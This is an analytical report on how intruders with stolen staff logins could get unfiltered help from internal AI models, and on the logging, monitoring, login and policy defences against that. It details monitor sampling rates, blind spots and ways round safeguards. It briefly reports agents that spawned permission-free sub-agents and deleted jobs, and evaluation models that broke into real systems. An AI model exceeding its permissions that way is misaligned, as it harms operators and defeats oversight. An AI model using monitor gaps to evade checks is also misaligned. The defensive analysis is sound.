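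A trained team can also get help elsewhere by reading the scientific literature, hiring people and using public models for work that looks legitimate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. Much of that knowledge is useful for medicine, and public models have to share some of it. Filtered public models withhold specific help with weapons. Fable 5 also withholds help with the most advanced biological research, for which it falls back to Opus 4.8.

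A user asking about established knowledge loses relatively little by falling back to Opus 4.8. In a test of practical virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%, while human experts averaged 22%. But Opus 4.8 has its own filters against weapons-related requests. An intruder asking about known pathogens would gain mainly from getting around those filters, while one doing advanced research would also gain from using the stronger model.

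The estimated marginal uplift also depends on the baseline. In 2025, Anthropic counted any harm beyond what attackers could have done with 2023 tools. By that standard, a helpful-only model from 2025 adds considerable risk even if someone could now download a similar model. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies report how much more uplift their internal models provide than public ones. That difference would shrink as public models improve.

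The 2023 baseline makes sense for judging what AI as a whole has added to the danger. It also stops developers from excusing their own risks by pointing to a competitor's. But other models already exist when a breach happens, so estimating what the breach itself adds requires a comparison with what the intruder could have used that day without it.

### Two hundred requests in one day

A calculation with invented rates shows how the premises work together. Suppose an intruder gets into a staff account and makes 200 harmful requests in a day. With the public safeguards, the model would have given useful answers to 5% of them, or 10. Without safeguards, it gives useful answers to 60%, or 120, and lacks the ability to do so for the other 80.

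The safeguards would have prevented 110 of the 120 answers. Suppose an open-weight model would have answered 80% of the same requests equally well. The intruder could then have got 96 of the 120 answers without breaking in, so the breach provided only 24 that weren't available elsewhere. With the safeguards in place, the intruder would have got 10 answers, 8 of them available elsewhere, so the breach would still have provided 2. The missing safeguards therefore account for 22 of the 24 answers that the intruder couldn't have got elsewhere.

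In general, if the intruder makes N requests, the number added is

N × (u − s) × (1 − o)

where u is the share answered without safeguards, s is the share answered with them, and o is the share of those answers that an open model could match. The formula assumes that o is the same for both groups of answers. In the example it gives 200 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 22.

| Situation (all rates invented) | Answered with safeguards | Answered without | Open model could match | Answers added |
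|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 60% | 80% | 22 |
| New model far ahead of open ones | 5% | 60% | 10% | 99 |
| Open model just as good | 5% | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Public safeguards easy to jailbreak | 55% | 60% | 80% | 2 |
| Filters off, but the model refuses most requests itself | 5% | 10% | 80% | 2 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, missing safeguards matter much more on a model that is well ahead of the alternatives. A helpful-only version of an outdated model adds little, and so does the newest model in any field where its safeguards hold. Before its announcement, the helpful-only Mythos Preview had new abilities and no safeguards.

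Counting answers treats a minor tip and a working exploit as equal, although one exploit could do more damage than the other 21 answers combined. The answers that an open model can't match are also likely to be the difficult ones, and an attacker who goes to the trouble of stealing access probably wants those. For such an attacker, 80% would be too high an estimate of what an open model could replace.

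In biology, by contrast, if a project needs every step to work, 22 extra answers may be useless without the twenty-third. The intruder's benefit would then depend on how long they kept access, although Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a good plan in a short session and follow it later without the model.

### When the increase is small and when it is large

Missing safeguards barely worsen a breach if the intruder makes ordinary requests, or if a downloadable model would do the job. They worsen it only slightly if the public version is easy to jailbreak, or if the stolen account lacks only filters and the model itself refuses the intruder's questions. A beginner in biology may also gain little, because the answers don't supply the practical skill needed to use them.

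Missing safeguards give a skilled attacker a large advantage when the stolen access is to a new model, in a field where the public version has strong filters and open models are well behind. Finding and exploiting new software flaws was such a field in the summer of 2026. In the Firefox results, the unrestricted version scored 88% and the public version 9%, and the best open model completed no attacks on the Chrome flaws. The advantage will probably shrink as open models improve.

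For advanced biology, the increase could be large for a well-funded team, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

In most of the recorded cases, missing safeguards added little risk. Nothing suggests that either leaked xAI key gave access to models with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic judged the risk from its contractors' conversations to be low. A trained biologist with the contractors' key might have got answers that Anthropic's customers couldn't, although the model would still have refused some requests.

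## Logging, detection and how long access lasts

Safeguards also affect how long an intruder keeps access. When a classifier blocks a request on an ordinary account, the developer can log the event, have someone review it and ban the account. If the account is exempt from the classifiers, the model may answer the same request without alerting reviewers.

### Blocked requests as alarms

When a model refuses a request because of its training, the refusal is only text in the conversation, and nobody at the company learns of it unless a monitoring system scans that text. A blocking classifier produces a result for each request, which the server can store with the account's name and the time. Legitimate users also trigger the classifier, so a single block is weak evidence of misuse, but forty blocks on the same subject in one afternoon would be a good reason to look at the account.

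A developer can also raise an alarm without blocking anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

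The method also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so harmful requests from ordinary accounts don't always raise an alarm either.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 conversations are harmful (an invented figure). A monitor with the same rates would flag 39 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would read about 27 flagged conversations for each harmful one found. Developers try to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to react to far fewer harmless biology questions, while still generally catching harmful questions and those about dual-use research, which could serve medicine or weapons.

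A company may want to save time by switching off alarms for staff whose work sets them off all day, but the accounts with the fewest restrictions would then get the least attention.

### Eleven months without alarms

Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. It released its first model with blocking biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms that its data-labelling vendors' workers use.

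The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each. Some feedback work leaves little room for misuse because workers only rate a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority of these workers could have open-ended conversations about whatever they liked.

The cause was a flag, a marker attached to a request that determines how the server treats it. Anthropic meant this flag for internal use, but the vendors' traffic carried it too. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic writes that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The company kept the raw conversations, but someone would have had to decide to search them. Anyone checking the alerts would have seen no sign of harmful questions on the platforms.

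A company can turn off filters for testers and still log their questions. Testers may need answers that a filter would block, but they rarely need their questions to go unrecorded.

The workers had a right to their accounts, so using them wasn't access theft. However, anyone who stole one of the 50,000 logins would have had the same classifier-free access and raised no alarm. An attacker may also have been able to get an account by being hired. Anthropic left the vetting of workers to the vendors, and it says many vendors couldn't have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for people with limited resources who want a known type of chemical or biological weapon. In a footnote, it adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

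Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among its protections. Anthropic now says it had overlooked the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has raised the February rating to low because its protections were weaker than it had believed. It has found no evidence that anyone used the gap to work on a weapon.

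### A model's review of the conversations

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reports where the transcripts came from and how many of them staff read.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
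| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All other use | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of real harm, partly because most conversations were short, while a weapons project would need weeks of repeated help, according to rud.is.

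thezvi agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous, but thinks a single exchange could matter a great deal to a group stuck on one particular problem. Short conversations also don't rule out a long project. A patient person could ask one question a day and start a new conversation each time.

Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly to catch patterns like this. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is mentions Sonnet 5 connecting one worker's separate conversations.

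Sonnet 5 may also have missed some conversations, and neither account gives its error rate. The 78% that Zhang and colleagues measured is only a rough guide, because they tested a different model and compared it with another classifier rather than with correct labels. If Sonnet 5 caught the same share of the transcripts that deserved a closer look, the 62 would be out of about 79, and nobody would have read the other 17.

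Anthropic got only 1,197 flags, which suggests that Sonnet 5 used a strict standard. If conversations averaged five exchanges (an invented figure), there were about 27 million of them, and a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 270,000 flags. A strict standard keeps the number of flags low enough for people to read, but it usually misses more of the harmful conversations.

Reading only a random sample is a bigger weakness. If a malicious person had been hired as a red-teamer, their transcripts would most likely have been among the 378 from red-teaming, of which staff read 8%. If ten of those 378 had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Transcripts from an intruder with a stolen employee login would probably have been among the 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

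The review is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse by ordinary contractors, but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person with a plausible reason to ask. Anthropic writes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Telling a thief from a researcher

Anthropic's own teams and planned red-teaming exercises produced 95% of the flagged transcripts. If the alarms had been working, most alerts would have been about legitimate work. A reviewer would expect a biology red-teamer to ask about a dangerous virus, so the same question from a thief using that person's account would not stand out. The wording of a request therefore does little to help a reviewer identify a thief.

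The device and location are more useful. A request from an unknown computer, or from a country the employee isn't in, suggests that someone else is using the account. Anthropic lists device authorisation and location restrictions among the controls that protect its weights, so it presumably already collects some of this information. But if an attacker uses malware to send requests from the employee's own laptop, the device and location will match the employee's.

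Request volume and timing can still reveal such an attacker. An account that normally sends 30 requests a day may suddenly send 500, or be active at four in the morning. These signs are less useful for employees who run automated tests or leave agents working overnight, since their accounts are busy at all hours.

The subject of a query is most useful for detecting an intruder when it doesn't fit the account holder's role. Asking how to grow viruses is routine for a biology tester, but a chip engineer has little reason to do it. The most dangerous accounts are therefore the hardest to check, because the staff who can use helpful-only models often ask harmful questions as part of their work. A careful intruder can also avoid suspicious subjects, as the Discord group reportedly did.

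Each of these signs is weak evidence alone, but they are stronger in combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 2,000 staff accounts, and each sign appears by chance on 2% of them in a given week, independently of the others. An alarm based on one sign would go off falsely about 40 times a week. Requiring two particular signs together would reduce that to less than once a week, and requiring three would reduce it to about once in 62 weeks. In practice the signs are not independent, so these combined false alarms would be more frequent. For example, an employee on a business trip may log in from a new location, at odd hours and on a borrowed laptop.

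### One day of access against fourteen

The exposure window is the time from when unauthorised access becomes possible until someone cuts it off. In the invented example of 200 harmful requests a day, an account with safeguards gave 10 useful answers and an account without them gave 120. Suppose the company bans the first account after one day because of its blocked requests, while the second raises no alarm and stays open for 14 days.

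| | Cut off after 1 day | Cut off after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Account with safeguards | 10 answers | 140 answers |
| Account without safeguards | 120 answers | 1,680 answers |

The intruder gets 10 answers from the first account and 1,680 from the second, or 168 times as many. The lack of refusals and filters accounts for a factor of 12, and the longer access accounts for a factor of 14. If the company kept the second account free of safeguards but detected the intruder after a day, the total would fall to 120. If it restored the safeguards without shortening the access, the total would fall to 140. In this example, faster detection therefore reduces the total about as much as the safeguards do.

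The calculation makes some generous assumptions. An intruder may run out of useful questions before the fourteenth day, and 200 harmful requests every day might attract attention even without classifiers. Some accounts with safeguards would also last longer than a day before being banned, particularly if the intruder's requests looked harmless individually. If an open-weight model could match 80% of the answers, as before, the break-in would provide 336 answers that weren't available elsewhere, compared with 2 from the account with safeguards.

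Fourteen days is a moderate choice. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about that long, and the first leaked xAI key worked for at least 59 days. Anthropic shut the contractors out so soon after the tip that only earlier detection could have shortened their access much.

### How closely a company can watch its own staff

A developer can still monitor an account that has no classifiers, and it can in principle watch its employees more closely than its customers. It manages employees' laptops, knows what each of them works on and can ask them whether they sent a strange request. It can keep their conversations for as long as it likes, whereas some customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their data. There are also far fewer employees than customers, so a reviewer can learn what is normal for each team.

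Anthropic says it monitors internal use by having older Claude models read part of the traffic after the fact. rud.is has collected the rates at which they do this from the August report, which covers events up to 15 July.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Answers with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other answers with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
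| Requests to common coding agents that might lead to an action with real effects | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to thezvi, a second stage of filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the real problems. After this filtering, researchers read about 50 cases a week themselves.

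Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch a model that deceives its user, sabotages its task or weakens the company's security. It is more scrutiny than many companies give their software, but the model would treat someone with a stolen login as its user, and faithfully answering their questions about a virus isn't deception or sabotage. The monitors would have a better chance of catching an intruder who told a coding agent to search for passwords, because that threatens Anthropic's security.

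The intruder's choice of tool also affects the chance of detection. Suppose that they send 200 requests a day in a plain chat, where a monitor reads 0.02% of the traffic, and that the system selects each request independently. The chance that the monitor reads at least one of their requests is about 4% on the first day and 43% over 14 days. For requests with signs of tool use, the rate is 0.2%, which raises those chances to 33% and over 99%. The monitor would still have to recognise the request as a problem. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of the monitoring, although it logs most of that use and could search it later.

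In an incident from the same report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If an intruder had only asked questions on such an account, there would have been no missing jobs to alert anyone.

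Tests run by outside partners had a similar problem. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's evaluation incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems, happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The models ran without cyber safeguards in these tests. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests.

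Anthropic extended its offline monitoring in August and has also expanded its logging of activity on its own machines, so that unexpected behaviour shows up as it happens. For some evaluations, a new classifier stops a model that tries to break out of its test environment and immediately alerts a person. These changes bring internal use nearer to the ideal of close supervision, but the new classifier, like the older monitors, monitors the model's behaviour and not who is using it.

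Outsiders have checked little of this. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which describes the system. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call this review "relatively lightweight". They based it only on the company's internal version of the report, and it doesn't cover the section on biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the gap on its feedback platforms.

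Other developers may watch their staff more closely than Anthropic does, or hardly at all. The Next Web noted in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards.

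## Defences against stolen staff access

Monitoring works only once an intruder is sending requests. Other defences can prevent the theft of a login, make a stolen login useless on another computer, or keep it from giving access to the most dangerous models.

### Before login

A hardware key replaces the one-time code with a secret that an employee can't type into the wrong page. When the employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a matching pair of numbers: a private one that never leaves the key and a public one that the site stores. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the page it is showing, and the key signs both with the private number. The site uses the public number to check the signature. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the attacker's server gets no signature that the real site would accept, even if the employee is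 fooled.

Requiring security keys for login stops relayed logins and makes a stolen password useless by itself. It doesn't protect a session token that malware copies after login, and it may not stop device code phishing, where the employee logs in to the genuine site. If the help desk gives one-time codes over the phone to employees who have lost their keys, an attacker who convincingly impersonates an employee can get one too.

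A company can also tie logins to laptops it manages. It enrols each laptop in advance by creating a private key inside the laptop's security chip, which signs with the key but doesn't release it. The login server accepts only enrolled laptops, and the model's server requires a new signature with each request. A thief who copies the session token to another computer can't produce that signature. If the company checked the laptop only at login, a token copied afterwards would work anywhere until it expired. The login check is still needed, because an attacker who relays an employee's login could otherwise get a token bound to their own device.

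Programs that query a model can use short-lived keys. The program proves its identity to a central service and gets a new key that expires after, say, an hour, instead of keeping one key for months. With this system, the xAI key that worked for at least 59 days would have expired before most people could have found it. Short-lived keys are less useful if malware is running on the machine that requests them, because the malware can copy each new key.

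Secret scanners search code for text that looks like a key. A scanner on a programmer's computer can block an upload, while one that searches public sites can only report a key that is already public. Both work best on keys with a recognisable pattern and can easily miss an ordinary password. The warning also has to reach someone who will act on it, which didn't happen when GitGuardian's email went only to the xAI employee. A company can have its scanner cancel exposed keys automatically, but this may break any program that was using them.

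Some stolen keys never appear in public code. In 2025, Anthropic was paying firms to look for black markets in exempt customers' keys, and those firms also watched for reports of other leaked API keys. Anthropic didn't mention staff logins, although the same firms could presumably look for those too. They may find a key that a thief offers for sale, but not one that a thief keeps for private use.

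### Between login and model

A valid login doesn't have to give access to every model. The server can keep a list of approved accounts for each version and refuse everyone else. If Mythos Preview had had such a list and the vendors' accounts had not been on it, the Discord group would not have gained access by guessing the model's address. Delaney and colleagues also separate permission to query a model from permission to fine-tune it or handle its weights. An employee who only needs to query the model can be given that permission alone, so that someone who steals their login can't retrain it.

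Stix and colleagues recommend granting internal access based on need, and possibly security clearance, and creating two dedicated bodies inside the company to supervise deployment and enforce the rules. They were mainly worried about misaligned AI, but limiting access also leaves fewer logins worth stealing. According to thezvi, Anthropic was cautious with Model 2, its most capable internal model, and started with a limited deployment in places with better controls.

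Time limits further reduce the number of logins that give access to a helpful-only model. Suppose 40 testers each need the model on five of the 65 working days in a quarter. If their permission is permanent, all 40 logins give access every day. If it lasts only for the five days, about three logins do on an average day, and a thief with one random tester's login has about an 8% chance of getting in that day. The thief could wait for the tester's next project, but the stolen login might stop working first.

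Permission can also be limited to a stated purpose. If a tester has access for virology questions until Friday, a request to write malware on Thursday is suspicious even though the account is valid.

A company can require a second person to approve access to helpful-only models. The tester says which version they need, why and for how long, and a colleague confirms the request. A thief who requests access from a stolen account then also has to fool the colleague, which is harder if the colleague checks by phone or in person. But a thief can use any permission the tester already has, and approvers who see many requests may stop reading them closely. In 2025, Anthropic described its own two-person rule as a protection for weights. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that they grant helpful-only access on application and for a limited time, so they already have part of this system.

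### During use

A developer can leave classifiers on for staff by default and exempt each person only from the filters that obstruct their work. A virologist's exemption, for example, would not cover exploit writing. In 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement for vetted customers, in which it could exempt them from certain classifier actions and withdraw the exemption if it found misuse. If staff accounts worked this way, a thief with an ordinary employee's login would face much the same filters as a customer, though one with the virologist's login would still get unfiltered answers about viruses.

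The controls Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026 to keep employees from accidentally running less protected agents might also hinder a thief, depending on their design, which Anthropic didn't describe. A warning or a safer default setting may be enough to prevent accidents, but a thief could ignore the warning or change the setting. If the server blocks less protected agents unless the user has separate permission, a thief would need that permission too.

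Recording should be controlled separately from filtering. The server can save each request, with the account, device and model version, before any filter runs. Turning off a filter then doesn't stop the recording, unlike on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where one flag controlled both. The person using the account also shouldn't be able to turn off the recording. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report describes some simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal use.

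A limit on requests per credential slows an intruder. In the earlier 14-day example, a limit of 50 requests a day instead of 200 would have cut the intruder's useful answers from 1,680 to 420. If the limit is close to what the account's owner normally uses, the owner may also run out of requests early and report it. A limit may not stop someone who wants a single exploit, because one long session may be enough. Staff who run automated tests also need limits in the thousands.

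Alerts on unusual use produce many false alarms, but decoys should produce far fewer. In 2025 Anthropic listed honeypots, fake targets meant to attract intruders, among its security measures. A company could similarly set up an address that follows its usual naming pattern for models but has no model behind it. Employees would have no reason to send requests there, so any request would be worth investigating. The Discord group guessed Mythos Preview's address from such a pattern and might have tried a decoy while doing so.

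An alert helps only if someone takes it seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flaws in the environments it uses to train models, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### After discovery

Once a company learns of a theft, it has to shut off all of the intruder's access, which may be more than they originally stole. If the intruder used an employee's session to create a new API key, that key may still work after the session ends. Agents the intruder started may also keep running. The company therefore has to reset the password and check which keys, permissions and jobs the account has created since the theft.

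The developer can prevent some of the harm by reading the intruder's conversations with the model. If the model wrote an exploit for a browser, the developer can warn the browser's maker, which may be able to fix the flaw before attackers use it against many people. The developer needs complete records of the conversations to know whom to warn.

Employees can help the company discover a theft sooner. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they train staff to recognise phishing and coercion, and whether staff who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. An employee who expects punishment for clicking on a link may keep quiet for days while the intruder keeps using their account.

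### Two attacks on the same tester

For example, a biology tester might have permission to use a helpful-only model until Friday. In one attack, she types her login into a relayed copy of the company's login page, and the attacker tries to get a session token to use on another computer. In a second attack, malware takes over her laptop.

| Defence | Phished session token | Compromised laptop |
|---|---|---|
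| Hardware key at login | Stops the relay | No effect, since she logs in herself |
| Signature from an enrolled laptop | Stops the attack | No effect |
| Short-lived sessions and keys | Cut the attacker off within hours | Little effect, since the malware can use the next ones |
| Scans for leaked secrets | No effect unless someone publishes or sells the token | No effect unless someone publishes or sells what the malware copies |
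| Permission for each model version | No effect, since she has permission | No effect, since she has permission |
| Time limit on permission | Ends helpful-only access on Friday | Ends helpful-only access until her next approval |
| Second person's approval | No effect until she needs a new one | No effect, even on later approvals |
| Classifiers | Block subjects outside her exemption | Block subjects outside her exemption |
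| Recording and request limits | Preserve evidence and limit the volume | Preserve evidence and limit the volume |
| Alerts on device or location | Likely to go off | Unlikely to go off |
| Cancelling sessions and keys | Ends the attack | Fails while the malware is still running |

If the company accepts only hardware keys, the phishing attack fails at the login page. If it also accepts one-time codes as a backup, the attacker can relay a code and pass that check. The login server then requires a signature from an enrolled laptop, which the attacker's computer can't provide. The tester's laptop could, but it is connected to the fake page and doesn't sign for that address. A token copied from one of her earlier sessions would also fail, because the model's server requires a signature with each request.

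Without device binding, an attacker who phished a tester could use her session and permissions to open the helpful-only model. Requiring her to touch her hardware key before each helpful-only session would still keep the attacker out. Without that requirement, the attacker could use the model, and the company would depend on an alert about the unfamiliar computer. If the attacker had phished an accountant instead, the list of approved accounts would have stopped the attack.

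Malware on the laptop is harder to defend against. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its devices and uses software that detects suspicious behaviour, but it claims only that these measures block "less sophisticated malware". Poisoned packages can be difficult to catch because they often run inside programming tools that the company has approved.

In this attack, the tester logs in to the genuine site with her own key, and the malware sends requests through her open session. Device binding does not stop it because the requests come from her laptop, whose chip provides the signature the server requires, just as it would for her own requests. Requiring a touch of the hardware key would restrict the malware to times when she is present, but the malware could still use a session she had just opened or prompt her for a touch when she was expecting to give one.

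The remaining filters and request limits still work when malware uses a tester's access, because they don't depend on who sends the request. If the tester is exempt only from the biology filter, the other filters make it hard for the malware to obtain an exploit. Its requests about biological viruses look like the tester's own work, but a request limit reduces how many it can send.

The company also has to change the order of its response and disconnect the tester's laptop before giving her new credentials. If it cancels her sessions while the malware is still running, the malware gets a new session when she logs in again. Reviewers then have to separate her requests from the malware's. Both came from the same machine under the same name, so reviewers may have to ask her which requests she remembers making.

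### What developers say they do

Besides device checks, Anthropic's May 2025 security report listed hardware keys, session timeouts and access based on each employee's role. These measures were meant to protect weights and critical systems, so they may not all apply to an employee who only queries a model. The security standard behind them also excluded state-sponsored groups that specifically target Anthropic, so the company did not claim it could usually stop a government that singled out one tester for phishing.

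By August 2026, Anthropic had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It had also made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Both steps make it harder to reach the weights with a stolen login. Anthropic didn't announce a similar reduction for accounts that can query its internal models.

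thezvi quotes a more ambitious plan from the August risk report, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. This could catch an intruder in an employee's account, but thezvi thinks Anthropic isn't close to achieving all the measures it plans for that stage.

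Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to keeping API keys outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works. A separate program can add the key to each request, so that neither the model nor any malware in the sandbox can read it. Anthropic also asks testers to check the sandbox's settings before every evaluation and to have monitors that end a run if the model exceeds its limits. In a later post about evaluation incidents in which models broke into real systems, Anthropic says partners must meet its demands before running such models.

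These practices deal mainly with models that misbehave. A thief who stole a tester's stored key could still use it, unless Anthropic restricted where the key works. In August, Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

OpenAI's safety framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, calls for safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This covers an outsider using an employee's login but doesn't specify which controls that person would face. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI described a more specific measure, the delay on new package versions, which helps keep malware off staff laptops. Google DeepMind's framework, which Delaney and colleagues also quote, suggests measures for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.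 That is a different problem from someone stealing a login and asking an obedient model for help. The xAI employee's key that leaked in 2025 worked from outside the company's network, so xAI hadn't tied at least that key to a staff device.

The main drawback of these defences is that they slow research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Everyday delays are smaller but ongoing. If 40 testers each wait half an hour for approval three times a week, they lose a total of 60 hours a week. People in a hurry may share an account, save a key in a file or ask for an exemption that never expires, and each gives a thief another way in. An agent working overnight can't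 touch a hardware key, so its owner may be tempted to give it a permanent key. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had exceptions and bypasses to remove from its controls.

### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic holds several security certifications that require outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These are evidence of a working security programme, but auditors don't normally try to reach a helpful-only model with a stolen login. Anthropic says outside experts also reviewed an early design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements, but it didn't list them.

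METR's reviews show why outside checks are useful. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered a survey Anthropic relied on to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR's later review of the misalignment section looked at monitoring, but neither review assessed how well Anthropic protects staff logins. Anthropic plans a further review with METR of the evaluation incidents.

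The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It hadn't done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft using internal messages and code, and published the model's criticisms, but a company's own model isn't an independent reviewer. The Office of Rep. Casar doubts that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the evaluation incidents on their own. Those incidents involved models in outside test environments, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the company would notice someone using a stolen staff account.

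Delaney and colleagues recommend penetration tests (authorised mock attacks) that simulate a malicious insider helped by a well-resourced outside group, such as an intelligence service. A similar test could start with a copied session token or an infected staff laptop. The testers would try to reach a helpful-only model and record which control stopped them and how long the company took to notice. No developer appears to have published the results of such a test.

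## What safety frameworks and laws require

A developer's own safety framework and a few recent laws determine whether it must guard against stolen staff logins or report those it finds. A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Frameworks and laws deal at length with stolen weights and with customers who misuse a product, but only some of their rules cover an outsider who uses an employee's login to query an internal model.

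AI companies' safety frameworks came before the laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If lawmakers relied on the companies' account of the dangers, the laws may also leave out any risks that account omitted.

### The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy

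Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first covered the theft of employee credentials most directly. Anthropic (2023) separated the risks of possessing a powerful model from the risks of using one. Among the risks of use it listed "misuse by internal users (compromised or malicious)", which includes misuse by an outsider who has stolen a researcher's login.

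Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. For such models, Anthropic promised to run automated misuse detection on use by its own staff as well as by customers. It would log all internal requests and answers, keep them for at least 30 days and monitor them for abnormal activity.

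Anthropic's security appendix added a rule: "Limits must be placed on the number of inferences for each set of credentials." Such a cap would have limited what a thief could get from one stolen login, but Anthropic didn't specify a number. The appendix also ruled out ways of using a model that could bypass monitoring. The contractor platforms later bypassed monitoring for eleven months.

These ASL-3 rules never became binding for any model. Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024 and first released a model under ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

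### Who counted as an insider in version 2.2

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of its safety framework named fewer specific measures and set more general goals. The company moved its detailed plans to a web page and called them non-binding. That page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the security measures the company was planning at the time, such as requiring a colleague's approval for access to weights and using decoys that include fake weights. The list does not include a cap on inferences per credential.

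Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights" to meet its ASL-3 security standard. That wording doesn't cover someone who only asks a model questions.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill.

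Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. Its main worry at this level was that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible. It therefore concluded that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights didn't change the risk much.

An outsider with a stolen login isn't an insider in the ordinary sense, and the standard's structure supports that reading because it lists attackers by who they are. Criminal hackers and corporate spies are in scope, and a criminal who phishes an engineer with access to the weights is still a criminal hacker. The standard excluded governments that single out Anthropic, whichever login they used.

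The distinction between a dishonest insider and an outsider with stolen credentials is hard to maintain in practice. If Anthropic had designed its controls assuming they needn't stop a dishonest engineer with access to weights, they might not stop a criminal using that engineer's session either.

The deployment standard in version 2.2, which counts employees as users, is the more relevant part for an attacker who takes no weights. Before giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic had to show that other controls, such as vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response procedures, gave equivalent assurance. The standard covers credential theft indirectly, because an outsider using a tester's account has got past the access controls. But it doesn't specify which attackers those controls must withstand, although the security standard does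 specify this for weights.

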